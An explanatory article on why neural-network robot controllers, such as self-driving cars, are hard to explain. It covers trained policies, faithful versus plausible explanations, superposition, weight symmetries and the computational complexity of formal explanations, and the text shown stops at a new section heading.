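# Why neural-network robots are hard to explain, and which explanation methods work

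## How a trained network controls a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse arm, a drone, or a care robot that fetches medicine. A controller connects the robot's sensors to its motors, using a function called a policy to determine what the robot does from what it senses. For decades engineers mostly wrote policies by hand, as rules and equations. In a growing share of robots, the policy is now a neural network, a very large formula whose constants come from training on examples. These robots can handle situations that nobody managed to write adequate rules for. But when one does something odd or dangerous, people often cannot explain why, even if they can look up every constant in the formula.

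### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of many small calculators, its units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products along with one further constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The commonest such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero:

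activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.6. If its inputs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is 0.65, and so is the activation. If the first input drops to 0.1, the sum is −0.15, so the activation is zero. The activation changes with the input while the weights stay the same. A network's units form layers. In a driving network, the first layer processes the pixels of a camera image, each later layer processes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the steering command.

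Training sets the weights. A compact example comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, where Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built a nine-layer network that steers a car from a single front camera. It has about 250,000 adjustable numbers but some 27 million connections, because the early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The team recorded about 72 hours of people driving, kept the stretches where the driver was following a lane, and paired each image with the driver's steering at that moment. Training then reduced the average of

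(network's steering − driver's steering)²

over those images. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower this error, and the training program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. After a great many nudges the network steers much as the drivers did. Nobody chose the value of any particular weight, and nobody wrote down the rule that the finished weights add up to.

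The team also never specified what a road looks like. When they displayed the activations of the network's first two layers for an image of an unpaved road, the outline of the road was clearly visible. For an image of a forest, the activations were mostly noise. This is decent evidence that training had produced something like a road detector, but it doesn't show how the later layers turned that outline into a steering angle.

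The main alternative to training a policy by imitating people is reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, usually in simulation, and a training program adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward that the engineers define. The resulting policy is again a set of weights.

### A written rule and a trained policy

Suppose an engineer writes a braking rule by hand: if an object is in the car's lane, divide the distance to it by the closing speed, and brake if the result is under two seconds. At 20 metres and 12.5 metres per second, the result is 1.6 seconds, so the car brakes. If the car ever fails to brake, the detector may have missed the object, the distance reading may have been wrong, or two seconds may have been too short for a wet road. Each fault needs a different repair, and the engineer can find out which one occurred by checking the logged values for each step.

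A trained policy may have no two-second threshold for an engineer to find. To make the car brake earlier, the engineer changes the training examples and trains the network again. This shifts weights all over the network, so someone then has to test whether anything else has changed. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) contrasts neural networks with decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions. An engineer can trace a tree's logic back over several steps to its source, but can't easily do that with a neural network. Goodall thought this would matter most after a crash, because without knowing why a vehicle behaved as it did, nobody can fix the problem and be sure it won't happen again. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because engineers can retrain on the failed case and measure whether the failure gets rarer. However, they can't be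 sure that the same cause won't lead to another failure in a scene that looks different.

Goodall doubted written rules too. A literal ban on harming people would forbid hard braking, since it causes whiplash, and no list of exceptions could cover every freak accident and new road design. He pointed to machine translation, where systems trained on examples had outperformed rules written by experts. Bojarski and colleagues also wanted to avoid a collection of "if, then, else" rules. They argued that people choose intermediate steps such as lane detection because those steps are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. They reported no comparison with a modular system, so in 2016 it was a prediction that a network trained without those steps would drive better. Their car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and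 turns from one road to another.

### Three designs

Most driving systems, and many other robots, follow one of three designs, which differ in how much of their intermediate output a person can read.

A modular system splits the job into stages. One stage turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, the next predicts each object's path, and a planner chooses the robot's own path. A person can read the object list, the predicted paths and the plan. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the log may show that the detector listed the cyclist as a signpost, so investigators know which stage to examine. But the detector is usually a neural network itself, so the log shows where the mistake entered but not why. A well-known weakness of modular systems is that errors pass down the chain. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous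 Driving* how noise in perception grows as later stages process it. The narrow formats that make the system readable also leave out information, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder.

An end-to-end policy removes the hand-over points. NVIDIA's steering network, for example, takes in pixels and outputs a steering value. Other versions output waypoints, a short list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Waypoints show where the car is about to go, but not why. Bojarski and colleagues noted that they could not cleanly separate the part of their network that picks out road features from the part that steers. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes more structured "modular end-to-end" systems. These typically keep recognisable stages and train them together, so a person can still display detected objects and predicted paths. In many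 of them, though, the planner also receives activations from the earlier stages, so it may act on more than the displayed objects.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is built from a large model trained on images and text. It takes camera images and often an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and outputs movements or a driving path. Many VLAs also write reasoning text, which *BLUE* (2026) describes as scene descriptions or chains of reasoning generated before the control outputs. A person can therefore inspect the instruction, the reasoning text and the path.

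How well the text explains the robot's movement depends on how the system uses it. Hu and colleagues divide VLAs into single systems, where one model both reasons and acts, and dual systems, where a slow language model guides a faster planner. In some dual systems the guidance is text, so the text is an input to the movement. In others it is a block of numbers that people can't interpret. In a single system, the same network produces both the text and the movement, and the movement may depend on the text heavily or hardly at all.

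Researchers in this field tend to think that language makes models more interpretable. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) even argues that driving models without language offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. Language does give people something to inspect, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is the model's actual reasoning.

### What an explanation can be

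The decision basis of an action is whatever in the robot and its input determined that action. For the written braking rule, it is the measured distance, the closing speed and the two-second threshold, while for a trained policy it is somewhere in the image, the activations and the weights. A system is opaque when people can see every number in it and still cannot say why it acted.

Secrecy is a different problem from opacity. A manufacturer that refuses to show its software is secretive, even if the software is a ten-line rule that any programmer could follow. A court order or a disclosure law can end secrecy, but disclosure doesn't make a network understandable. A manufacturer could publish all 250,000 numbers in a steering network, and the public and its own engineers might still not know why the car made a particular swerve. Opacity can also help a manufacturer keep a secret. Goodall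 worried that a carmaker might train its vehicles to protect their own occupants at other people's expense, and that this preference could stay hidden in a complicated network until someone analysed long-term crash trends.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network that was not built to be read. It might be a picture with the important pixels highlighted, or a sentence from a second model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing software, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was right.

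A car might brake because of a shadow on the road while a pedestrian is standing nearby. A text generator trained on human explanations could then produce "braking for a pedestrian". This would satisfy the passenger, but an engineer who read it in the log would miss the fault with shadows and leave it unfixed. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss generators of this kind and conclude that their explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone has to act on it, such as a judge who trusts an explanation of a prediction about reoffending.

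An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Suppose a tool highlights random content words whenever a model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. People's approval of an explanation does not prove it is faithful either. If they could judge faithfulness by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

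Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will fail to match it on some inputs. They prefer to grade methods by how faithful they are, for which models and on which kinds of input. This standard seems right for robots. A method that is reliable on dry motorways but fails at night is still useful if its users know about that limitation. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models designed to be readable, since someone has to verify that a model is "inherently interpretable".

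### Motion, time and injury

Neural networks are opaque in chatbots and image classifiers too, but a robot adds a feedback loop, because each action changes what its sensors pick up next. Bojarski and colleagues encountered an early example of the problems this causes in self-driving cars. A network trained only on good human driving has few examples of recovering from a mistake, so the car slowly drifts off the road. To correct this, they added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the general pattern, known as compounding errors, in which a small mistake carries the robot into a situation that its training examples hardly cover, where it is likely to make further mistakes.

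Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied learners that see only an expert's demonstrations and do not know exactly how the machine responds to commands. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, they proved that for some tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. Earlier work had shown that for discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, the errors grow at most polynomially.

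The result concerns worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it. In their simulations, policies did better when they committed to several actions at a time or generated actions by refining random noise. They also proved that plain imitation works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. NVIDIA's shifted images seem to be an informal version of this remedy.

This makes accidents harder to explain. The last steering command before a collision may have been reasonable given that the car could no longer avoid the crash. An explanation of that command could be faithful and still leave out the small error, seconds earlier, that put the car in that position.

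A person also has too little time to approve the reasons for each command before the car carries it out. NVIDIA's system runs at 30 frames a second, so at 100 kilometres an hour the car travels just under a metre between frames. Goodall cites American highway guidance that allows drivers 200 to 400 metres at that speed to perceive and respond to an unusual situation. That is 7 to 14 seconds, or more than 200 frames, though the guidance is meant for complex cases and is at the upper end of response times.

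A robot can injure people, and some injuries will occur even if it works perfectly. Goodall describes an automated car waiting at a traffic light, boxed in by queued vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car cannot avoid being hit, though it may be able to affect how it is hit. People will want to know why the car acted as it did, even if nothing malfunctioned.

### Four people who ask why

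Different people need different explanations. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that sets separate requirements for different audiences. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the person receiving it. This definition requires both intelligibility and something close to faithfulness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar division in its concept paper on machine learning, separating the explanations that engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators need from those that people need while using the system.

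Engineers want to change the robot, so an explanation is useful to them if it points to something they can fix, such as a gap in the training data or a reliance on shadows. EASA's list of purposes for explanations includes finding leftover bias and checking that the model has no unintended behaviours. Engineers have time and expertise, so the explanation can be long and technical, but an unfaithful one leads them to fix the wrong thing.

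The operator, who may be a pilot, a safety driver or the owner of a care robot, has to decide whether to rely on the machine or step in. EASA asks for explanations that are clear, timely and relevant to the task, and notes that more detailed explanations take more mental effort to follow. Winfield and colleagues imagine the user of a care robot asking "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if I fell down?" Answering the second question requires a prediction, and a wrong prediction could be worse than no answer.

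Certifiers decide whether the robot may operate at all, so they must consider situations that have not happened yet. An explanation of a single past action helps little with this. Winfield and colleagues expect certifiers to need evidence of how the maker tested the system and, for trained systems, details of where the training data came from. EASA concedes that even its own process for assuring the quality of training may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. It has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

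An accident investigator has to establish what caused the accident so that it does not happen again. EASA wants recorders to preserve enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, using memory that survives a crash if the system is airborne. Winfield and colleagues would ideally also record details of the internal decision-making. If the investigator has the logged inputs and an exact copy of a neural network's weights and software, they can often rerun the network to get a complete record of the decision, consisting of several million numbers that include the final command and every activation that led to it.

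## Why connection strengths do not read as reasons

The investigator's several million numbers are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them. But the numbers are also hard to interpret in networks small enough to check by hand, such as a brake controller with two inputs.

### Two braking networks

Let v be the speed, in metres per second, at which a car is closing on the object ahead, and let d be the gap in metres. For now, neither is negative. Network A has one hidden unit, meaning a unit between the inputs and the output:

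brake = ReLU(v − d)

Network A brakes when the closing speed v is larger than the gap d, which means the car would cover the gap in under a second. An engineer can read this rule from the weights, which are +1 on v and −1 on d, and see that the unit stands for "closing too fast".

Network B has three hidden units:

brake = ReLU(v) − ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − v)

| v | d | Network A | ReLU(v) | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d − v) | Network B |
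|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 − 5 + 3 = 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every non-negative v and d. B's first two units pass v and d along unchanged, so B computes v − d + ReLU(d − v). If v is larger, the last term is zero and the output is v − d. If d is larger, the last term is d − v and the output is zero.

No unit in B is active exactly when the car is closing too fast. The only unit that compares speed with gap is active when the car is safe. Its connections from the gap and to the brake are both positive, so someone following them would conclude that B brakes because the gap is large. In the second row of the table, this unit adds 3 to the brake command, more than any other unit, yet the car doesn't brake because the unit only raises the command from −3 to 0. If the brake hardware ignores negative commands,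 the unit makes no difference to the car.

Networks A and B behave the same on the inputs so far, so for those inputs it is defensible to say that they have the same reasons and that B's inner workings don't matter. But the networks differ when the object ahead is pulling away. If v is −1 and d is 5, network A still gives 0, whereas B gives 0 − 5 + 6 = 1 and brakes for a car that is driving off. Engineers could not have found this difference by testing only cases in which the car was closing on something. They therefore can't ignore the internals, even though reading them one weight at a time gives the wrong answer.

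### One weight in different situations

How much the weight of +1 from the gap to B's third unit matters depends on the situation. If the weight is raised by 10%, nothing changes at v = 3 and d = 2, because the unit stays off. But at v = 2 and d = 5, the unit's activation rises from 3 to 3.5, and the car now brakes slightly when it shouldn't.

Once you know which units in a ReLU network are on, the output is a linear function of the inputs. An input's effect on the output is the product of the weights along each path that runs only through active units, summed over all such paths. When d is larger than v in network B, the gap has two such paths to the brake, worth −1 and +1. They cancel, so widening the gap does not change the braking. When d is smaller, only the −1 path is left, and each extra metre reduces the braking by one. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible combinations of on and off.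 B's three units have eight, of which only two occur when both inputs are positive. A hundred units have about 10³⁰, although many of those can never occur.

Network A also shows how a robot's feedback loop can hide a cause. Suppose it gives a brake command every half second, equal to the speed, in metres per second, that the car loses before the next command. The car starts 5 metres from an obstacle, closing at 4 metres per second, and doesn't brake at first. At 3 metres it loses 1 metre per second, at 1.5 metres it loses another 1.5 metres per second, and it comes smoothly to rest.

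Now suppose glare causes the sensor to report a gap of 6 metres when it is actually 3. The car doesn't brake, and half a second later it is 1 metre away and still closing at 4 metres per second. It then brakes hard, shedding 3 metres per second in half a second. Every number the network used in deciding to brake hard was correct. The cause was the false 6-metre reading one decision earlier, which the sensor has since corrected.

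In a real car, the network can make dozens of decisions between a cause and its effect. The effect also depends on the tyres, the road surface and perhaps another driver's reaction, none of which are in the weights. An engineer might find the cause by replaying the log in a simulator, but not by studying the network alone.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Many networks, like A and B, behave identically despite having different connection strengths. If someone swaps two hidden units along with all their connections, the network computes the same sums in a different order. A layer of n units has n! such orderings: 6 for network B, about 3.6 million for ten units, and roughly 10¹⁵⁸ for a hundred. Weights can also be rescaled. ReLU(10v − 10d) is ten times ReLU(v − d), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the behaviour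 unchanged. Any positive factor works, and each unit can have its own, so a large weight is not evidence of a strong reason. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses both symmetries to tighten estimates of how complex a network is.

These two symmetries are fairly harmless. Reordering variables or converting metres to feet doesn't make a program much harder to understand. The change from A to B is more serious because it alters what the units respond to. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, anyone can replace a unit with its mirror image and add a linear term to make up the difference. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a converse for networks with one hidden layer. Apart from redundant and shared units, two sums of ReLU units can differ by just a linear term only if the units in one are mirror images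 of the units in the other.

Deeper networks have further symmetries that span several layers, and *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) characterises all of them. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks where each pair of neighbouring layers has only one possible set of weights, apart from trivial changes, but the whole network has more than one. Checking each pair separately would not reveal the network's other possible sets of weights.

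How often this happens is less clear. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some weight settings have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Their experiments on untrained networks suggested that extra symmetries become more likely with depth and less likely with width. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) reaches the broader conclusion in its title, where "identifiable" means roughly that the network's behaviour determines its weights. The 2023 theorem doesn't cover a steering network that narrows from thousands of pixel values to one number, but overall, the results suggest that the weights are often close to unique. So alternative weights are probably not the main reason trained networks are hard to read. Even a unique set of weights is unreadable if the network's units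 don't stand for anything a person would recognise.

### Patterns across many units

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted two ways for a network to represent things. A local representation gives each thing its own unit, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. To store a new item in a distributed representation without wiping out the old ones, training changes a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes all push the same way for the new item, so they add up, but they mostly cancel for unrelated items.

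In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas is similar, it will now also tend to predict that gorillas like onions, although it was never trained on that fact. This is useful in a robot, since a car that has learned to leave room for wobbling cyclists may then leave room for scooters. But each weight helps to store many patterns, so it is "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds any one item. An engineer looking for the weights that control how the car treats scooters will find that the same weights affect how it treats cyclists and, to some extent, everything else.

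A distributed pattern can still be readable. Suppose two units represent a pedestrian as (0.71, 0.71) and a cyclist as (0.71, −0.71). The first unit responds equally to both, so its activation alone doesn't identify either. But adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 recovers the pedestrian signal, and subtracting instead of adding recovers the cyclist signal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation like this to show that mixed units are not proof of overcrowding. It also reviews evidence that random starting weights can produce mixed units in networks that had room for every feature. In these cases, a person who knew the right directions could read every feature, but overcrowding is a harder problem.

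### More features than units

A network may have far more features to keep track of than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When a network had five features and only two numbers to store them in, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest if the features were common. If they were rare, it kept all five, as directions in a plane pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A plane only has room for two perpendicular directions, so the five overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. Elhage and colleagues call this way of storing features superposition, and the unwanted traces interference.

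For three equally important and equally rare features in two units, they concluded that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are a pedestrian ahead, a wet road and a vehicle close behind, with these directions:

pedestrian = (1, 0), wet road = (−0.5, 0.87), vehicle behind = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two units hold the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the products.

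| Present | Two activations | Pedestrian reading | Wet-road reading | Vehicle-behind reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrian, wet road | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, a ReLU removes the negative readings and the result is exactly right. When two are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, the activations are the same as for a dry, empty road.

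Suppose a later unit triggers the brakes when the pedestrian reading is above 0.7. The car stops for a pedestrian on a dry road but not on a wet one, where it needs more distance to stop. A tester who tried each hazard separately would find nothing wrong.

Interference can also inflate readings. In the pentagon example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), two neighbouring features each read 1.31 instead of 1 when both are present. The errors are larger for features two corners apart. If features 1 and 3 are present, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained used a small negative bias to remove faint false readings. In this case, a bias of −0.31 would remove the readings for features 1 and 3 but leave a false reading for feature 2.

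Training can favour these arrangements because it minimises average error. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single number by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature is present independently with probability p, a network that stores one and ignores the other has an average error of p. A network that stores both fails only when they coincide, so its average error is 2p². At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002, so sharing cuts the average error fiftyfold. But all of the remaining error falls on the one-in-ten-thousand moments when both features are present. If the features are hazards, these may be the most dangerous moments, and an error measure that only counts frequency doesn't reflect this.

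The triangle is a simplified example, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) work through the same triangle in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, with red, green and blue as the features. They point out that if at most two features are present, the two activations still determine exactly which ones and how strongly. A more elaborate method than a fixed threshold could therefore recover the pedestrian on the wet road. No method can do this when all three features are present, because a pedestrian signal of one-third strength on its own would give the same activations as a full-strength pedestrian signal with the other two features at two-thirds.

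### What theory has added since 2025

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings from toy networks would apply to real ones. Later work has described the risk from interference more specifically and complicated some of their original account.

Much of the new mathematics concerns how many features can be present at once before readings fail. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can hold, in a form the next layer can easily read, grows exponentially with the number of units. Reading many of them at the same time is harder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of units that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features present. But Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature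 superposition* that, for any one fixed combination, a number of units roughly proportional to the number of features present is enough, with high probability.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap. With d units and n features, their method identifies which features are present in almost all random combinations of up to about d/log n features, but it is guaranteed to work for every combination only up to about √d features, even when the feature directions are well spread. Ignoring constants, in a layer with 10,000 units and a million features, the method could identify about 700 features at once in typical cases and about 100 in the worst case. This is reassuring about ordinary driving but less so for a certifier, because millions of kilometres of test driving mostly sample typical combinations, and a network could do well on all of them yet fail on a particular combination of far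 fewer features.

Real hazards also don't occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which common words, out of 10,000, appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Interference between related words often helped. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but did much better in real passages, where related words contributed to the reading. The other words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

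This makes hazards that often occur together, such as rain and darkness, less of a worry, because training may arrange the network's representations of them to reinforce each other. But a network might detect a child well near a school and poorly on a motorway, where the usual accompanying features are absent. This extrapolates from word lists to driving, but it gives testers a reason to try hazards out of context as well as in unusual combinations.

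Robots with memory have even less room, since they have to store both what happened and when. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on networks with two memory units that had to report each input after a delay. In the solutions the experimenters analysed, the networks kept five features with no delay, three with a one-step delay, two with a two-step delay, and one with a longer delay. Those solutions made up between 8% and 54% of the trained networks, so other arrangements are common.

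Suppose researchers had found all the correct features in two layers of a network and calculated how strongly each feature in the first layer affects each feature in the second. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows that many of these numbers would be interference, a by-product of crowding, so they couldn't all be read as reasons such as "pedestrian ahead strengthens braking". When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starting points, only the useful connections matched.

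In a more realistic toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference connections overlapped in size with useful ones, so size alone could not separate them. Researchers could tell them apart by removing each connection in turn and checking whether performance suffers, but ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. They also think it likely, though far from certain, that research on whether an AI system's aims are safe can disregard interference. Disregarding it seems riskier for a robot, because interference connections affect the output. In a small-scale test by Shi and colleagues, attackers could fool networks with tiny changes to the input until the networks had a separate dimension for every category, after which all 1,000 attempts failed.

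*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a network's features are essentially unique. If each input involves only a few features and the features occur in enough different combinations, any efficient alternative set needs at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. So there may be a correct list of features to find, as researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope. But they may have to redo the list for each new version of the software. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures how similarly ten separately trained networks arranged the same 30 features in ten dimensions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.17 when the features were unrelated and 0.88 when strong correlations in the data favoured a particular layout.

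### Whether opacity is only a matter of size

A sceptic could say that networks are hard to explain only because they are so large. Nobody can read a million lines of ordinary code in an afternoon either, yet people don't call it mysterious. On this view, a network is just a very long calculation, and faster tools will eventually make it readable.

Network B has only seven non-zero weights, few enough to keep in mind all at once, yet the natural reading of its third unit is wrong. So people can misread the weights of even a small network. But a sceptic can fairly reply that a few lines of algebra turn B into A, and that anyone who does the algebra can say exactly why B brakes. B therefore isn't opaque in the sense this subject needs, and it shows only that people can't read a network unit by unit.

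The algebra worked because there were only two on-off combinations to check. With more units, the number of combinations can grow exponentially, and computer scientists have proved that some kinds of explanation are hard to compute in general. Size matters a great deal because the parts can't be understood separately. A programmer can usually understand one function in a well-organised million-line program without reading the rest, but a reader can't make sense of any unit in network B without knowing what the other two are doing.

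Building a network by hand wouldn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Hinton and colleagues noted that people who set all the connections themselves find it easier to think they understand the result. They warned that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

A network with more units can even be less opaque. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a method that spreads a fixed number of weights over more units, so that each unit has fewer connections. Shi and colleagues report that in tests on logic problems this reduced the mixing of features within units and made the networks more accurate, with the largest gains where the most features had been sharing units.

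## What has been proved about computing explanations

Nobody can read a large network unit by unit, but a computer might still be able to find the reasons for an action. Theorists have worked out how hard this is for several exact definitions of a reason. For some definitions, there is probably no efficient method, but in small networks a computer can find explanations with a mathematical guarantee.

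### Three questions about one braking decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied three questions that people might ask about a single decision. A network with three yes-or-no inputs is enough to illustrate them. Let C be 1 if the camera detects an object ahead, R be 1 if the radar does, and N be 1 at night. The network has two hidden units:

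h₁ = ReLU(C − N)  h₂ = ReLU(R + N − 1)

The car brakes if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. In effect, it brakes on the camera's signal by day and the radar's at night.

| C | R | N | h₁ | h₂ | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
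| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Suppose that one night both sensors detect an object and the car brakes, as in the last row. The smallest change to the inputs that would have stopped it from braking is to change one input, the radar (R). Changing C or N alone makes no difference.

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that, held fixed, guarantees the same output whatever the other inputs are. No single input is enough here. Fixing only R = 1, for example, still allows the third row, where the car doesn't brake. Fixing R = 1 and N = 1 is enough, because the car brakes in both rows that match. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has two inputs.

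The remaining question, counting completions, is how many ways of filling in the unfixed inputs lead to a given output. With C fixed at 1, the car brakes in three of the four matching rows.

Another sufficient reason of size two is C = 1 and R = 1, which guarantees braking by day or by night. But h₁ was zero that night, so the camera's signal never reached the brakes. "Both sensors detected an object" is therefore a poor account of what made the car brake, even though it correctly guarantees braking. A sufficient reason describes the relation between inputs and outputs, and it need not follow the path of the calculation.

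### How the work grows

Three inputs give eight rows to check, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Researchers use complexity theory to study whether a problem can be solved faster than by checking every row. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually manageable. If a problem is NP-complete, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one, and most researchers believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that none exists. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can mean solving a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions.

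Barceló and colleagues compared multilayer ReLU networks with two simpler models. A perceptron is one weighted sum with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no path has two questions about the same input, and decision trees are a special case.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
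| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Sufficient reasons are easy to find for a perceptron by ranking the inputs by how strongly each one pushes towards the decision, then fixing the strongest until the rest can't reverse it. This method fails for multilayer networks because they can compute any logical formula. For example, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not", and h₂ in the braking network computes "radar and night". Someone could therefore build a network that contains a difficult logic puzzle, and explaining its output would require solving the puzzle.

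These results mostly support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simple models, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people generally consider readable. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability, and it clearly doesn't capture all of it, since a computer could quickly produce a sufficient reason that lists 10,000 pixels.

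They also proved, under some technical assumptions, that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even in networks with just one hidden layer.

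### Which situations should count

A sufficient reason must hold for every setting of the other inputs, including settings that never occur. Suppose that by day the camera always detects whatever the radar detects. Then the third row of the braking table never occurs, and the radar alone would be a sufficient reason if we counted only settings that occur. The problem is much worse for a camera image, because almost every possible setting of the free pixels is meaningless noise.

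An explanation method can ignore unrealistic inputs by using a second model to recognise realistic ones, but this can make explanations harder to compute. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that computing such an explanation is at least as hard as computing one for the second model. For example, a computer can find a sufficient reason with no surplus features for a decision tree in polynomial time, but the task becomes NP-hard if a neural network decides which inputs are realistic.

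Another remedy is to accept a set of inputs that makes the decision likely rather than certain. But fixing more inputs can then make an explanation worse. In the braking network, fixing C = 1 gives braking in three of four rows, but also fixing N = 1 gives braking in only one of two. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proved that this cannot happen if the probability is averaged over many decisions. A polynomial-time method can therefore find a set of inputs that largely determines a network's outputs across a fixed dataset and includes no unnecessary ones. The same task is NP-hard for a single decision.

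This is more useful to a certifier, who may want to know which sensors matter across a year of logs, than to an investigator with one crash to explain. But the guarantee covers only situations like those in the dataset.

### Finding the responsible units

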